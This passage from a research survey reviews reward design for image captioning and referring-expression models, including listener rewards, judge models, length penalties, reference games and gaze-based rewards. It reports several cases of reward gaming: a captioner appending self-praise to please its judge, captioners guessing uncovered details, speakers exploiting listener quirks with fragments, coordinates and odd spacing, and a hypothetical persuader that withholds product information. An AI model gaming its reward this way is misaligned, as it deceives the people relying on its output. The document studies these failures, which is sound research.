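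With UnifiedReward as the reward model, captions kept shrinking until the captioning model wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many short captions from image-generation datasets. The version tested on Prism had probably not collapsed that far, since it still scored 54.9 per cent on chart questions and the sample caption in the paper is a full paragraph.

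With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, captions became long and only loosely connected to the image. One description of a bar chart ends with several paragraphs about its own quality, including the claim that it is "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". Such praise can raise a judge's score even though it can't help a listener answer a question about the chart.

### How far to trust the comparison

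Prism closely resembles the listener reward. In both, a text-only model answers questions from the caption, and Prism's model is a fine-tuned version of the listener used in training. The judge-trained captioners were not trained this way. A speaker can also learn to suit one particular listener, as happened with the coloured shapes.

Later tests suggest that CapRL's captions are useful more widely. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested the released captioner on *CaptionQA* (2026), a separate benchmark of mostly four-choice questions, where it scored 82.6, compared with 70.0 for the untrained model. Its DCScore, which compares the facts in a caption with those in a human-written one, rose from 43.3 to 48.6. Xing and colleagues also used the captioner to recaption an existing collection of images and trained another vision model on the results. That model averaged 58.7 on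 12 benchmarks, compared with 56.7 when trained on the original captions for the same images. None of these tests included the judge-trained captioners, so the evidence for the 5.8-point gap between the listener reward and the better judge comes only from Prism.

The listener's advantage in that comparison does not seem to come from a length penalty. The 2025 reward is answer accuracy alone, and the paper describes no length term for either judge. *CapRL++* says that its image training includes the length term, but its results for this comparison are identical to the 2025 ones on every benchmark, so they almost certainly come from the same runs. A cap on length might have helped the captioner that judged itself, but it would not have helped the one whose captions shrank.

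The judges were also weak baselines. Both were small, and UnifiedReward was trained on text unlike the captions it rated. A preference reward model trained on comparisons of dense captions, with a length correction such as GR³, might have done much better.

The gap was smaller on video. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 41.2 on four benchmarks before this training, 44.7 after training with a model judge, and 47.5 after training with CapRL++. (The average counts the three parts of one benchmark, a test of locating events in time, as a single score.) This time the listener-trained model had the length and format terms, and it had also trained on images before video. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the judge-trained model had any of these advantages.

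The image training could account for much of the difference. The paper also reports scores for a captioner trained on the listener reward with videos only, covering one of the other benchmarks and two parts of the timing test. Its three scores average 25.0, and the judge-trained model's average 24.8. If the judge-trained model was also trained without images, the two rewards did about equally well on these three. On the remaining two benchmarks, which test general video understanding, the judge-trained model trailed the full CapRL++ model by 2.9 and 3.7 points.

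### Three times the length

The listener reward made captions longer too. When Ye and colleagues ran the released CapRL captioner, its captions averaged 403 words or tokens (the paper doesn't specify which), compared with 131 for the untrained model. If the unit is tokens, 403 is still far below the 2,048 at which the later length term takes effect.

When Yang and colleagues removed the length term, captions kept getting longer throughout training, and more than 30 per cent of responses were cut off at the maximum length. With the term, length settled into a stable range, and generating captions during training was about 9 per cent faster. Much of the extra text was redundant, since scores on several video benchmarks were comparable with and without the term. It persisted because redundant text doesn't lower the listener's accuracy.

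Length alone doesn't explain CapRL's success at answering questions. Ye and colleagues trained one version of their own captioner with a reward that did not involve answering questions. Its captions were almost as long as CapRL's, averaging 375, but it scored 76.3 on CaptionQA, about six points below CapRL. Training on answers evidently led CapRL to include more of the details needed to answer questions.

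### When guessing pays

A false statement lowers the listener reward only if it misleads the listener on one of the questions. The reward also treats a wrong answer the same as no answer, so the captioner's best policy is to guess, as in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for mistakes. Suppose the captioner is 40 per cent sure that a hand in the picture is wearing a glove, and one of the questions is about that. Mentioning a glove earns the point 40 per cent of the time. Leaving it out earns nothing if the listener replies that it can't tell, which its prompt allows, and earns the point 25 per cent of the time if the listener guesses among four options.

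The video results fit this account. The next table compares Qwen3-VL-4B before and after CapRL++ training, using language models as judges. Recall is the share of facts in a reference description that the caption includes, and precision is the share of the caption's statements that the judge accepts.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
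| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues accept that longer captions contain more mistakes, but point out that some rejected statements are true details missing from the references. That explanation is weaker for Dream-1K, where they had written denser references and told the judge to be lenient about plausible additions. The share of statements rejected on Dream-1K still rose from 10.6 to 17.7 per cent. If a caption also grew from 20 statements to 40, the number rejected would rise from about two to about seven.

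For images, the evidence is mixed. *CapRL++* reports that factuality rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different test, which breaks captions into single statements and checks each against the image. Averaged over nine datasets, the CapRL captioner scored 66.9 for correctness, compared with 67.8 for the model it started from.

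### A second reward for correctness

Tang and colleagues also tracked correctness while training a captioner on a question-answering reward. Late in training, the reward kept rising while correctness fell markedly. They conclude that the captioner was inventing details that no question covered. They also criticise CapRL for taking its questions from a single model, which may overlook parts of an image.

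Their own system uses questions from four models, about ten per image, and adds a reward for correctness. It splits each caption into up to five short statements, and a vision model rates how well each one matches the image. The total reward is a weighted average, with 95 per cent of the weight on correctness. False statements are rare, so correctness scores probably differ little between captions and need a large weight to have any effect.

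They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both together. For charts and for images that contain text, the table shows how well a model could answer questions from the captions and how correct the captions were.

| Training reward | Charts, answers | Charts, correctness | Text, answers | Text, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Answers only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
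| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding only correctness made captions much less useful for images with text, as one would expect if the captioner avoided mistakes by leaving things out. The case against rewarding only answers is less clear. On charts, that reward also improved correctness. On images with text, it lowered the answer score, which it was meant to raise, and hardly changed correctness. Using both rewards gave the best answer scores on both kinds of image and made the captions more correct than before training.

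This reward has no length term. Tang and colleagues describe the resulting captions as longer and more detailed, with fewer false statements.

### Rating the language as well

Ye and colleagues make a different criticism, arguing that training only for answers produces captions that are too long and read badly. In one of their examples, a photograph of a statue with a pigeon on its head, CapRL's caption is a numbered list. It describes spots on the stone as possibly "ants or insects" and a stone hand as a gloved one, probably a gardener's. The caption from Ye and colleagues' own model is much shorter, but it also describes the hand as gloved.

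Their system, BalCapRL, combines three rewards, all of which depend on a judge model:

- Precision is the share of a caption's statements that are true and "pointable", meaning that they concern something a person could point to in the image. "A red door" qualifies, and "adds depth" does not.
- Recall is the share of statements in a reference caption, written by GPT-5-mini, that the new caption covers.
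- The language score is an average of ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence.

The pointability rule guards against empty commentary like the self-judging captioner's. Without the rule, the captioner went on about serenity and the beauty of nature when describing three stone blocks, and it did worse than the untrained model on all three of the paper's main benchmarks.

The language score counts only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. The next table compares the finished system with CapRL when both start from the same model. CapArena uses a model to compare each caption with those of other systems, and a captioner scores above zero when it wins more often than it loses.

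| Captioner | CaptionQA | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 70.0 | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 82.6 | 48.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL | 75.0 | 50.8 | −3.8 | 175 |

BalCapRL gained five points on CaptionQA with captions a third longer than the originals. CapRL gained 12.6 points, but its captions were three times as long as the originals. But each benchmark favours the reward it resembles. CaptionQA is close to CapRL's reward, and DCScore checks a caption's statements one by one, as BalCapRL's precision and recall do.

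The two studies that used CapArena got opposite results. Tang and colleagues, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, found that CapRL's training raised the score from −6.9 to 17.6, while Ye and colleagues found that it lowered the score by almost 17 points. Even the untrained model's score differs by 27 points between the two papers, so the outcome depends heavily on how researchers run the test. The evidence that CapRL's captions read worse is therefore weak, although its printed examples are certainly repetitive.

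### Rewards that shorten captions

Ye and colleagues also varied the length rule, with equal weights on the three rewards. The limits are multiples of the reference caption's length.

| Version | Average length | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length rule | 81 | 71.6 | −32.5 |
| Upper limit of 3 only | 80 | 71.4 | −31.0 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 121 | 74.0 | −17.7 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | 203 | 75.3 | −19.0 |
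| Between 0.5 and 3 | 313 | 75.9 | −62.7 |
| No language score | 375 | 76.3 | −51.0 |

Without a length rule, captions became shorter than the untrained model's 131, and an upper limit made no difference. This captioner therefore needed a minimum length, unlike CapRL++, which needed a maximum. Ye and colleagues suggest that it wrote less to avoid mistakes. However, the version in the last row also had the precision reward, and its captions were more than four times as long. Removing the language score also disables the length rule, so the first and last rows differ mainly in whether the judge rated the language. That rating seems to account for most of the shortening, since the judge is instructed to mark down repetition, overloaded sentences and unnecessary detail.

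A judge can therefore limit length if its instructions call for concision. The judges in the CapRL comparison had no such instruction, and one of them came to favour long, empty captions.

When the average caption length rose from 203 to 313, the CaptionQA score rose by only 0.6 points and the CapArena score fell sharply. The direction of the CapArena change is more reliable than its size, because the paper reports scores of both −12.0 and −19.0 for what appears to be the same version of the system.

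No one in these four studies asked people to answer questions from the captions. The closest human evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who combined their three rewards into a single quality score and used it to rank captioning models. The ranking agreed closely with one based on people's choices between captions (correlation 0.956), but people were choosing the caption they preferred, possibly while looking at the image.

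## Repeated picture games that reward success and brevity

A dense caption has to make sense to a reader with no earlier conversation to draw on. People who talk about the same things repeatedly can build on what they said before, so they need fewer words each time. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, quote an example from a 1964 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which a description such as "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" could shrink to "martini" by the end of a game. Psychologists call a name that partners settle on in this way an ad hoc convention.

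### How people settle on short names

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman had 83 pairs of people play a reference game online with 12 tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. One person described each figure six times over the game, and the other clicked on the figure they thought was being described. Both then saw whether the choice was right.

Descriptions became much shorter, and they shrank more after a correct choice than after a mistake. Speakers tended to drop whole phrases at once and keep nouns. Words that a speaker had first used for only one figure were the most likely to be kept. Different pairs ended up with different names for the same figure, so no figure had a single best name.

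In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs became faster at choosing tangrams in general, but they sped up more for tangrams they had already discussed, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The history changes how the listener reads a short phrase, and so changes the phrase's score. The table gives invented probabilities for the 13-word martini description and its one-word replacement, with a length penalty of 0.1 per word.

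| Description | Listener's probability for the target | Log score | Log score minus length cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time, 13 words | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1.35 |
| First time, "martini" | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.71 |
| Later, 13 words | 0.99 | −0.01 | −1.31 |
| Later, "martini" | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The long description scores higher the first time, with or without the length cost. Later, "martini" scores higher only with the length cost, because shared history makes the short phrase good enough but not better than the long one.

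### Models that kept giving full descriptions

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested whether five models that take text and images as input would shorten their descriptions without further training. They compared the models with human games from *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019), in which players saw four similar photographs and described each one six times. The models played the same game as speakers, with GPT-4 as the listener.

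Given only the rules, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on, while two open models mostly repeated themselves. When Hua and Artzi told the models to shorten their messages gradually, the first three did so but kept introducing new words, so the listener had to interpret each message from scratch. These three came close to the human pattern only when they were also told to reuse key words from earlier messages and stick with the shortest version. As a listener, GPT-4 improved over the game much as people do.

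Later models have the same tendency. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of GPT-5 agents with pairs of people on tangrams. The second time people described a figure, they used 47.3 per cent fewer words than the first time. GPT-5 used 3.6 per cent fewer, from about 72 words to 69. Neither the people nor the agents were told to be brief, but people had a reason to be, because talking takes them effort.

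Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found that GPT-5 can develop stable descriptions without making them short. Over five rounds with ten tangrams, human pairs cut their messages from 20 words to 6 and improved their accuracy from 81 to 93 per cent. GPT-5 pairs improved from 56 to 99 per cent, but their messages barely shortened, from 58 words to 56. Pairs of one person and one GPT-5 agent reached only about 70 per cent accuracy.

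Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further during the game. Messages in the mixed pairs became about as long as those between people, but accuracy remained well below that of human pairs. Two GPT-5 agents with the same instructions understood each other's short messages very well. Scoring with a model listener can therefore overestimate how clear a model's short messages are to people.

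In some games, models don't even become more accurate. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had partners discuss 12 baskets in each of four rounds. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92 to 77 per cent, and their messages stayed long even though they were prompted to be concise. With GPT-5.2 describing and a person listening, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round. Part of the decline occurred because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies fast, though accuracy did not rise steadily in a few trial runs with more reasoning.

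*TRACE* (2026) also cites a study by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds, but pairs of five leading models formed no comparable conventions. These experiments don't cover the models that have since replaced GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries.

One remedy is to train on examples of people shortening their references. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took such examples from 2,000 television scripts. They trained models to prefer a character's shorter second mention of something over a repeat of the longer first mention. They also trained the models to prefer the full description at first mention, so that they wouldn't shorten it too early.

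In a word-guessing game unlike the training data, Gemma's messages then shrank by 26 per cent, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14 per cent. Human speakers got down to 17 characters, excluding about a third of them who kept changing their wording. Hua and colleagues suspect that those speakers misread the instructions.

### Preferring the shortest description that works

Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker without any examples of people shortening their descriptions. Their main speaker was a version of Gemma-3-12B that had not been tuned to follow instructions. Its input was four images, the record of the game so far and the current target. The listener was another copy of the same model, which they trained to match ordinary captions to images.

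The two models play games of 20 turns, in which each image is the target five times. On every turn, the speaker writes four descriptions, and the listener makes a guess from each one. The program then picks one description at random and adds it, with the listener's guess, to the record for the next turn. The researchers simulated 500 games with photographs and 400 with tangrams.

The training data from each game pairs the shortest description that led to a correct guess, marked as preferred, with each description that was longer or failed. In this invented example, the target photograph shows a red kite above a beach, and the other three also show kites.

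| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| a man flying a red kite on the beach | 9 | Right |
| red kite on the beach | 5 | Right |
| man on the beach | 4 | Wrong |
| kite | 1 | Wrong |

The five-word description is preferred to each of the other three, which gives three pairs. If all four guesses had been wrong, the turn would have given none.

Identity Preference Optimization then trains the speaker directly on these pairs, with no separate reward model. It aims to raise the odds of the preferred description over the other one by a fixed margin, compared with the odds before training. The fixed margin helps keep the speaker from drifting too far from its original language.

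A more obvious approach is to give each description one score, such as 1 for a correct guess minus a penalty for each word. Vaduguru and colleagues avoided this because there are many ways to combine success and brevity, and some are hard to optimise. In the kite example, a penalty above 0.25 per word would make the useless "kite" score higher than "red kite on the beach". For a picture that needs twelve words, a penalty above about 0.09 would cause the same problem. A very small penalty avoids this but may do little to shorten messages, unless the training method magnifies small differences, as GRPO does. The paper doesn't report testing a weighted score, so it isn't clear how much the pairs helped.

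The pairs still trade off success against length. Suppose the only two candidates are a short description that works in 70 per cent of similar games and a long one that always works. The short one is preferred in 70 per cent of the pairs, so training favours it even though it fails more often. A correct guess also counts the same whether the listener was confident or nearly chose another picture.

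No pair compares a description with those from earlier turns, so training never directly rewards a speaker for saying less than it did before. Descriptions must therefore get shorter because of the record of the game. Once the listener has linked a picture to a phrase, shorter descriptions succeed more often and so become preferred.

### Games with human listeners

People then played as listeners, using images the speaker had not seen in training. Each person played one game with this speaker and one with a speaker trained differently, without knowing which was which. Excluding incomplete games, this speaker played 63 games with photographs and 60 with tangrams.

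On photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter over a game, while listeners' success rose by 15 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 16 per cent according to its introduction. The paper gives the results only in a chart, which doesn't show which figure is right, and doesn't specify whether the increase is in percentage points. On tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent.

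The speaker shortened messages partly by dropping details that didn't help tell the pictures apart. In one game it stopped mentioning kites because two of the pictures had them. It mostly reused words from its earlier messages, and it dropped function words more than nouns, as people do. The speaker and its training listener were copies of one model, so they could have developed names that only they understood. The human results suggest this didn't happen to any serious extent.

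Vaduguru and colleagues also report that, by the fourth repetition of an image, listeners responded 52 per cent faster on photographs and 35 per cent faster on tangrams. They don't state the baseline for those percentages, but at the end of the game people answered this speaker significantly faster than each of the speakers it was compared with. Timing began when the message appeared, so some of the time saved may be reading time.

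The listeners' opinions reflected this gain with tangrams, where they preferred the trained speaker to the model it started from. With photographs, they rated all the models highly and had no clear preference.

The researchers also collected games between people, and not every speaker settled on short names. They classed 21 of 30 speakers as consistent on photographs and 6 of 12 on tangrams. The others kept changing their descriptions and used more words, and their listeners took longer to respond.

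### Removing brevity or success

To see which part of the training mattered, Vaduguru and colleagues trained two more speakers from the same starting model with the same settings. They trained one to prefer any successful description to any failed one, regardless of length. In the kite example, it would learn to prefer each of the two correct descriptions to each of the two wrong ones, but the nine-word description would not be compared with the five-word one. They trained the other speaker to prefer the shorter description in every pair, so "kite" would be preferred to all the others.

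The speaker trained on success alone was more accurate with human listeners than the one trained on success and brevity, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 per cent over a game. The paper's introduction reports that this speaker's accuracy increased during play, but the results section reports no improvement.

The success-only pairs don't reward length directly, but if longer descriptions succeed more often, they will be preferred in more pairs. Comparing the speaker trained on these pairs with the main one separates the effect of the listener's guesses from the effect of counting words. The listener's guesses alone did not make messages shorter, even though the speaker and listener had a shared history to draw on.

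The comparison is less informative about how much training for success lengthened messages. The human test on photographs used an instruction-tuned version of Gemma instead of the original speaker. The training data also differed in more than how they treated length, because a turn gives success-only pairs only when some guesses are right and others wrong.

The success-only speaker reused its earlier words and often repeated whole messages, so reuse didn't depend on the length penalty. It may not have come from the success reward either, because on tangrams even the original speaker repeated its descriptions word for word until the researchers added some randomness to its word choice.

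The speaker trained only for brevity did very badly, though the researchers tested it only with model listeners. On photographs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell almost to chance, which is 25 per cent with four images. Accuracy also fell on tangrams.

The size of the benefit depends on the model. When Vaduguru and colleagues repeated the combined training with Pixtral, another 12-billion-parameter model, messages shortened by 13 per cent over a game, from 8.95 words to 7.74. This test also used GPT-5-mini as the listener.

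### From four pictures to ordinary conversation

With only four images, a word or two can be enough to identify the target. The speaker also learned after every turn which image the listener had chosen, so it knew which short names it could safely reuse. People rely on such feedback too, since they shorten their descriptions less after a mistake, but a chatbot often never finds out whether its user understood. The model was also always the speaker, as Jones and colleagues point out. In their own game, the two partners took turns describing, and the model often failed to adopt names that the human proposed.

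Word count is a crude measure of the effort communication takes. It treats a rare word the same as a common one and ignores the effort of working out a terse phrase. The faster responses suggest this did little harm here, but in a longer conversation, an unfamiliar abbreviation could save the speaker a few words and create much more work for the reader.

A short message can also succeed by leaving out something the listener would have wanted to know. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a model that quickly persuades someone to choose a particular product by withholding important information about it. In a picture game, both players want the listener to pick the image the speaker had in mind. But a salesperson can succeed in a way that harms the customer, and a reward for success and brevity would treat both kinds of success the same.

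## Training a speaker on predicted listener gaze

In repeated picture games, a speaker can shorten a description once its listener has learned what the description refers to, but a speaker that describes an object only once has to be clear and brief on the first attempt. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, found that models' descriptions are often neither clear nor brief.

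Their dataset, RefOI, has 1,485 photographs, each with one marked object. Two thirds of the photographs also contain other objects of the same kind. People described each object three times in writing and twice aloud. Other people then saw the photograph without the mark and tried to click on the object.

These listeners found the object 92.2 per cent of the time from people's spoken descriptions and 89.3 per cent from written ones. With descriptions from GPT-4o, the best model tested, they succeeded 59.8 per cent of the time, and 48.1 per cent when other objects of the same kind were present. In most of the failures, the description fitted several objects.

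Ma and colleagues measured redundancy by having people mark the words that helped in descriptions that identified the object. The remaining words made up 7 to 9 per cent of human descriptions and 89.8 per cent of GPT-4o's. Telling GPT-4o to be as concise as possible lowered its share to 52.8 per cent, but its success rate also fell, to 51.7 per cent.

Newer models follow such instructions better when the wording is forceful. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.5 agents used 76 per cent fewer words when explicitly ordered to keep shortening their descriptions than when told to be informative but concise, and their accuracy in the last round was still 97.5 per cent. The study did not include human participants.

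A speaker can also be trained against a listener model, but the model has to resemble a human listener. Ma and colleagues used a model that locates described objects, and it agreed with people only about two thirds of the time on whether a description worked.

### Predicting where listeners look

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, therefore trained their listener model on human eye movements. The recordings come from *Look Hear* (Mondal, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), in which 220 people viewed photographs while hearing an object described, and tried to look at that object as quickly as possible. An eye tracker recorded their fixations, the points where their eyes came to rest. The collection has 19,738 gaze paths for 2,094 pairs of photographs and descriptions.

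Wright and Suhr matched each word with the last fixation before the next word, allowing 200 milliseconds for the listener to process the sound. They then fine-tuned Molmo-7B, a vision-language model that can point to places in an image. It learned to predict each fixation from the photograph, the words so far and the earlier fixations.

On 92 descriptions kept out of training, the predicted path ended on the target 84.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for the gaze model of Mondal and colleagues. For each of the first five words, however, the older model's prediction was closer to the nearest human path, and many human descriptions are no longer than five words. The training data includes only cases where the person found the object, so the new model had no examples of people being misled.

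### A reward for each word

The speaker is another copy of Molmo-7B. During training it describes a marked object, and the gaze model, which doesn't know the target, predicts a fixation for each word. Wright and Suhr compared four ways of turning these fixations into a reward:

- Final look: every word earns 1 if the last fixation is on the target.
- Any look: every word earns 1 if any fixation is on the target.
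- First look: words up to the first fixation on the target earn 1, as does the end marker, and later words earn 0.
- Distance: each word earns the distance by which it brings the gaze closer to the target, divided by the distance at the start.

In this invented example, the gaze starts 100 units from the target.

| Word | Distance afterwards | Final look | First look | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
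| white | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| bowl | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| with | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 20 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| rim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The final-look reward gives "rim" and "bowl" the same score, even though the listener had already found the bowl. It discourages surplus words only if they make the listener lose the target. The first-look reward gives the two words different scores. Training rescales the rewards in each batch to run from −1 to 1, so a reward of 0 becomes −1, which penalizes each word after the first look.

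The distance rewards add up to 1 whenever the gaze ends on the target, however long the description is. Surplus words therefore don't lower the total, but their own rewards add up to 0, because training credits each word only with its own effect. After rescaling, a reward of 0 may become slightly positive or negative, depending on the rest of the batch.

For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained speakers with an ordinary Molmo listener that had not been trained on gaze. In one version the listener pointed to the object once, after the whole description, while in the others it pointed after every word so that they could use the same word-by-word rewards.

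### Success and length with human listeners

About 600 people heard the descriptions in synthetic speech and clicked on the object they thought was meant. The objects came from four test sets, two of them from RefOI. A description counted as successful if at least two of three listeners clicked on the target.

| Listener used in training | Reward | Success (%) | Words | Seconds to find target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
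| None | – | 75.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary | Final choice | 86.0 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary | Any look | 85.0 | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary | First look | 66.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary | Distance | 73.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Gaze | Final look | 77.7 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaze | Any look | 80.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze | First look | 73.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Gaze | Distance | 75.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| (Human descriptions) | – | 92.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

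The paper's abstract reports the rise in success to 80.0 per cent together with the fall in length to 4.0 words, but these results came from different speakers. The speaker that reached 80.0 per cent used 9.5 words, and the one that used 4.0 words was about as successful as the untrained model.

Rewarding each word separately shortened descriptions with either listener. With the distance reward, the speaker used 4.0 words when trained against predicted gaze and 4.4 when trained against the ordinary listener, so most of the brevity there must come from the form of the reward rather than the human data.

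The gaze model had a larger effect on description length when the reward was the same for every word. With this any-look reward, the speaker trained with the gaze model used 9.5 words, while the one trained with the ordinary listener used 24.4. One possible reason is that the gaze model learned from short human descriptions and is less accurate on long ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because a listener trained on the same recordings to predict only the last fixation led to descriptions of more than 21 words.

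The speaker trained on the final-choice reward had the highest success rate but used many surplus words. People clicked before its description had finished in 41 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent for the speaker trained on the gaze model's distance reward and 5 per cent for human descriptions.

### Shorter in every scene

The gaze-trained speakers did not learn when extra words are needed. In the RefOI photographs, people used 5.0 words on average when there were several objects of the same kind and 1.4 when there was only one. The speaker trained on gaze distance used 3.6 and 3.9 words, respectively. The other three gaze-trained speakers also used slightly fewer words when there were several objects of the same kind, even though a short description is more likely to be ambiguous in those photographs.

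A small check of redundancy also gives little sign that training removed surplus words in particular. In a sample of 50 descriptions, the untrained model used an average of 13.4 unnecessary words and the speaker trained on gaze distance used 3.3, but the descriptions had shrunk by nearly the same proportion. If the sample was of typical length, more than 80 per cent of the words were unnecessary both before and after training. That count seems too strict, since it leaves less than one useful word in a four-word description. The short descriptions were also more often ambiguous.

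Wright and Suhr used lists of keywords to count the types of words each speaker used. The speaker trained on gaze distance was the only model that relied mostly on location, as people do. Wright and Suhr did not measure word order, but in one of their examples, the untrained speaker describes a white bowl and its sauce before its location, while the speaker trained on any look begins with "Bottom-left corner". A speaker trained with the ordinary listener made the same change, so the example is weak evidence that training on gaze affects word order.

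### Other ways to remove surplus words

A final-choice reward can also produce short descriptions if it includes a length penalty. Wright and Suhr tried a penalty of 0.05 per token, but tested it only with a model, Qwen2.5-VL, as the listener. The table also includes a speaker trained only to imitate 1 per cent of a set of 8,800 human descriptions.

| Speaker | Success with Qwen (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|
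| Untrained | 45.7 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary listener, final choice | 61.9 | 19.7 |
| The same with a length cost | 61.1 | 9.5 |
| Gaze, any look | 51.8 | 8.9 |
| Gaze, first look | 54.2 | 5.2 |
| Imitation | 60.3 | 3.3 |
| (Human descriptions) | 89.0 | 3.5 |

The length penalty halved the length of the descriptions with almost no drop in success. They were about as short as those produced with the gaze model's any-look reward, and they succeeded nine percentage points more often. A speaker trained by imitation did nearly as well with a third of the words, and adding gaze training afterwards made it worse.

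Qwen's results may favour the speaker trained to imitate human descriptions. Qwen understood human descriptions almost as well as people did, but found the target from the untrained model's descriptions only 46 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for people. This bias is less likely to explain the success of the speaker trained with a length penalty, which didn't imitate human descriptions. Wright and Suhr point out that gaze rewards don't require tuning a penalty, although they tried only one penalty value.

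Training a speaker on listeners' final choices can shorten its descriptions even without a penalty for length. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, had people pick out one of several balls in a 3D scene from descriptions by LLaVA-1.5. When a listener chose the wrong ball, training made the description more probable for that ball and less probable for the intended one. After 200 descriptions, average length had fallen from 61.1 tokens to 15.6, and success with human listeners had risen from 58.9 to 69.3 per cent. Rewarding only the successful descriptions left the average at 54.6 tokens, so knowing which ball a listener wrongly chose apparently provides useful information that a simple success score leaves out.

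In principle, gaze still has an advantage over counting words because it can show when a redundant word helps. *A computational model of reference production based on listener visual-search costs* (Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez, 2021) simulates a listener who can notice colour from the corner of the eye but must look straight at an object to judge its material. "Red" can then speed up the search even when "cup" would be enough. The model's preferences correlated at 0.93 with people's ratings of how natural descriptions sounded, compared with 0.70 for a model that penalised length.

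Faster search doesn't explain every redundant word. Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica (2026), in *Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special*, found that speakers added a redundant detail more often when it was easy to perceive, but mentioned colour more than ease of perception could explain. A speaker trained on gaze might therefore use fewer colour words than people do and still be easy to follow. Wright and Suhr's results don't show whether their speakers kept the redundant words that speed up search.

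### Errors left to exploit

Fitting the listener to human behaviour prevented some bad habits. The ordinary Molmo can interpret image coordinates, and a speaker trained with it on the first-look reward gave only coordinates in 0.8 per cent of its descriptions. The gaze-trained speakers almost never did this. Another speaker trained with the ordinary Molmo put double spaces in 53 per cent of its descriptions, sometimes breaking up words so that the synthetic speech garbled them.

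The gaze model also had weaknesses. Speakers trained on its final predicted gaze broke their descriptions into fragments such as "Dark-haired man. Pink shirt. Red-bordered box.", and the average number of full stops rose from 1.2 to 2.9. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target. Mentioning the red box was also no help to a person, because the box marked the target only in the speaker's copy of the picture.

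The first-look reward has a more basic flaw, because a gaze can cross the target on its way to something else. With that reward, the predicted gaze stayed on the target only 37 per cent of the time after reaching it. The speaker trained on it had the best or nearly the best success rate of the four gaze-trained speakers when Qwen was the listener, but the worst with people. When Wright and Suhr removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, the reward went up while descriptions shrank to one or two tokens.

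The method also did not work for other speakers without retuning. For LLaVA-1.5, training on gaze distance lowered success with Qwen from 28.3 to 20.5 per cent, while the ordinary final-choice reward raised it to 53.0 per cent.

One remedy is to keep updating the model that supplies the reward. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains models to imitate chatbot users, with a second model judging whether a conversation looks real. When the researchers trained the judge only once, the imitations became easier to tell from real conversations. Retraining the judge along the way prevented this. Wright and Suhr trained their gaze model only on human-written descriptions and then kept it fixed. Updating it in the same way would require recording people's eye movements again as they listened to the speaker model's descriptions, including the ones that misled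 them.

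## Spoken drone alerts planned around what the listener knows

The gaze-trained speakers described an object the same way to every listener. An assistant that keeps track of what its listener has already been told can leave that out and use the time for something else. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit tested such an assistant with people monitoring four drones. Its warnings can be as short as "battery low", with no mention of which drone.

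### The task and its two assistants

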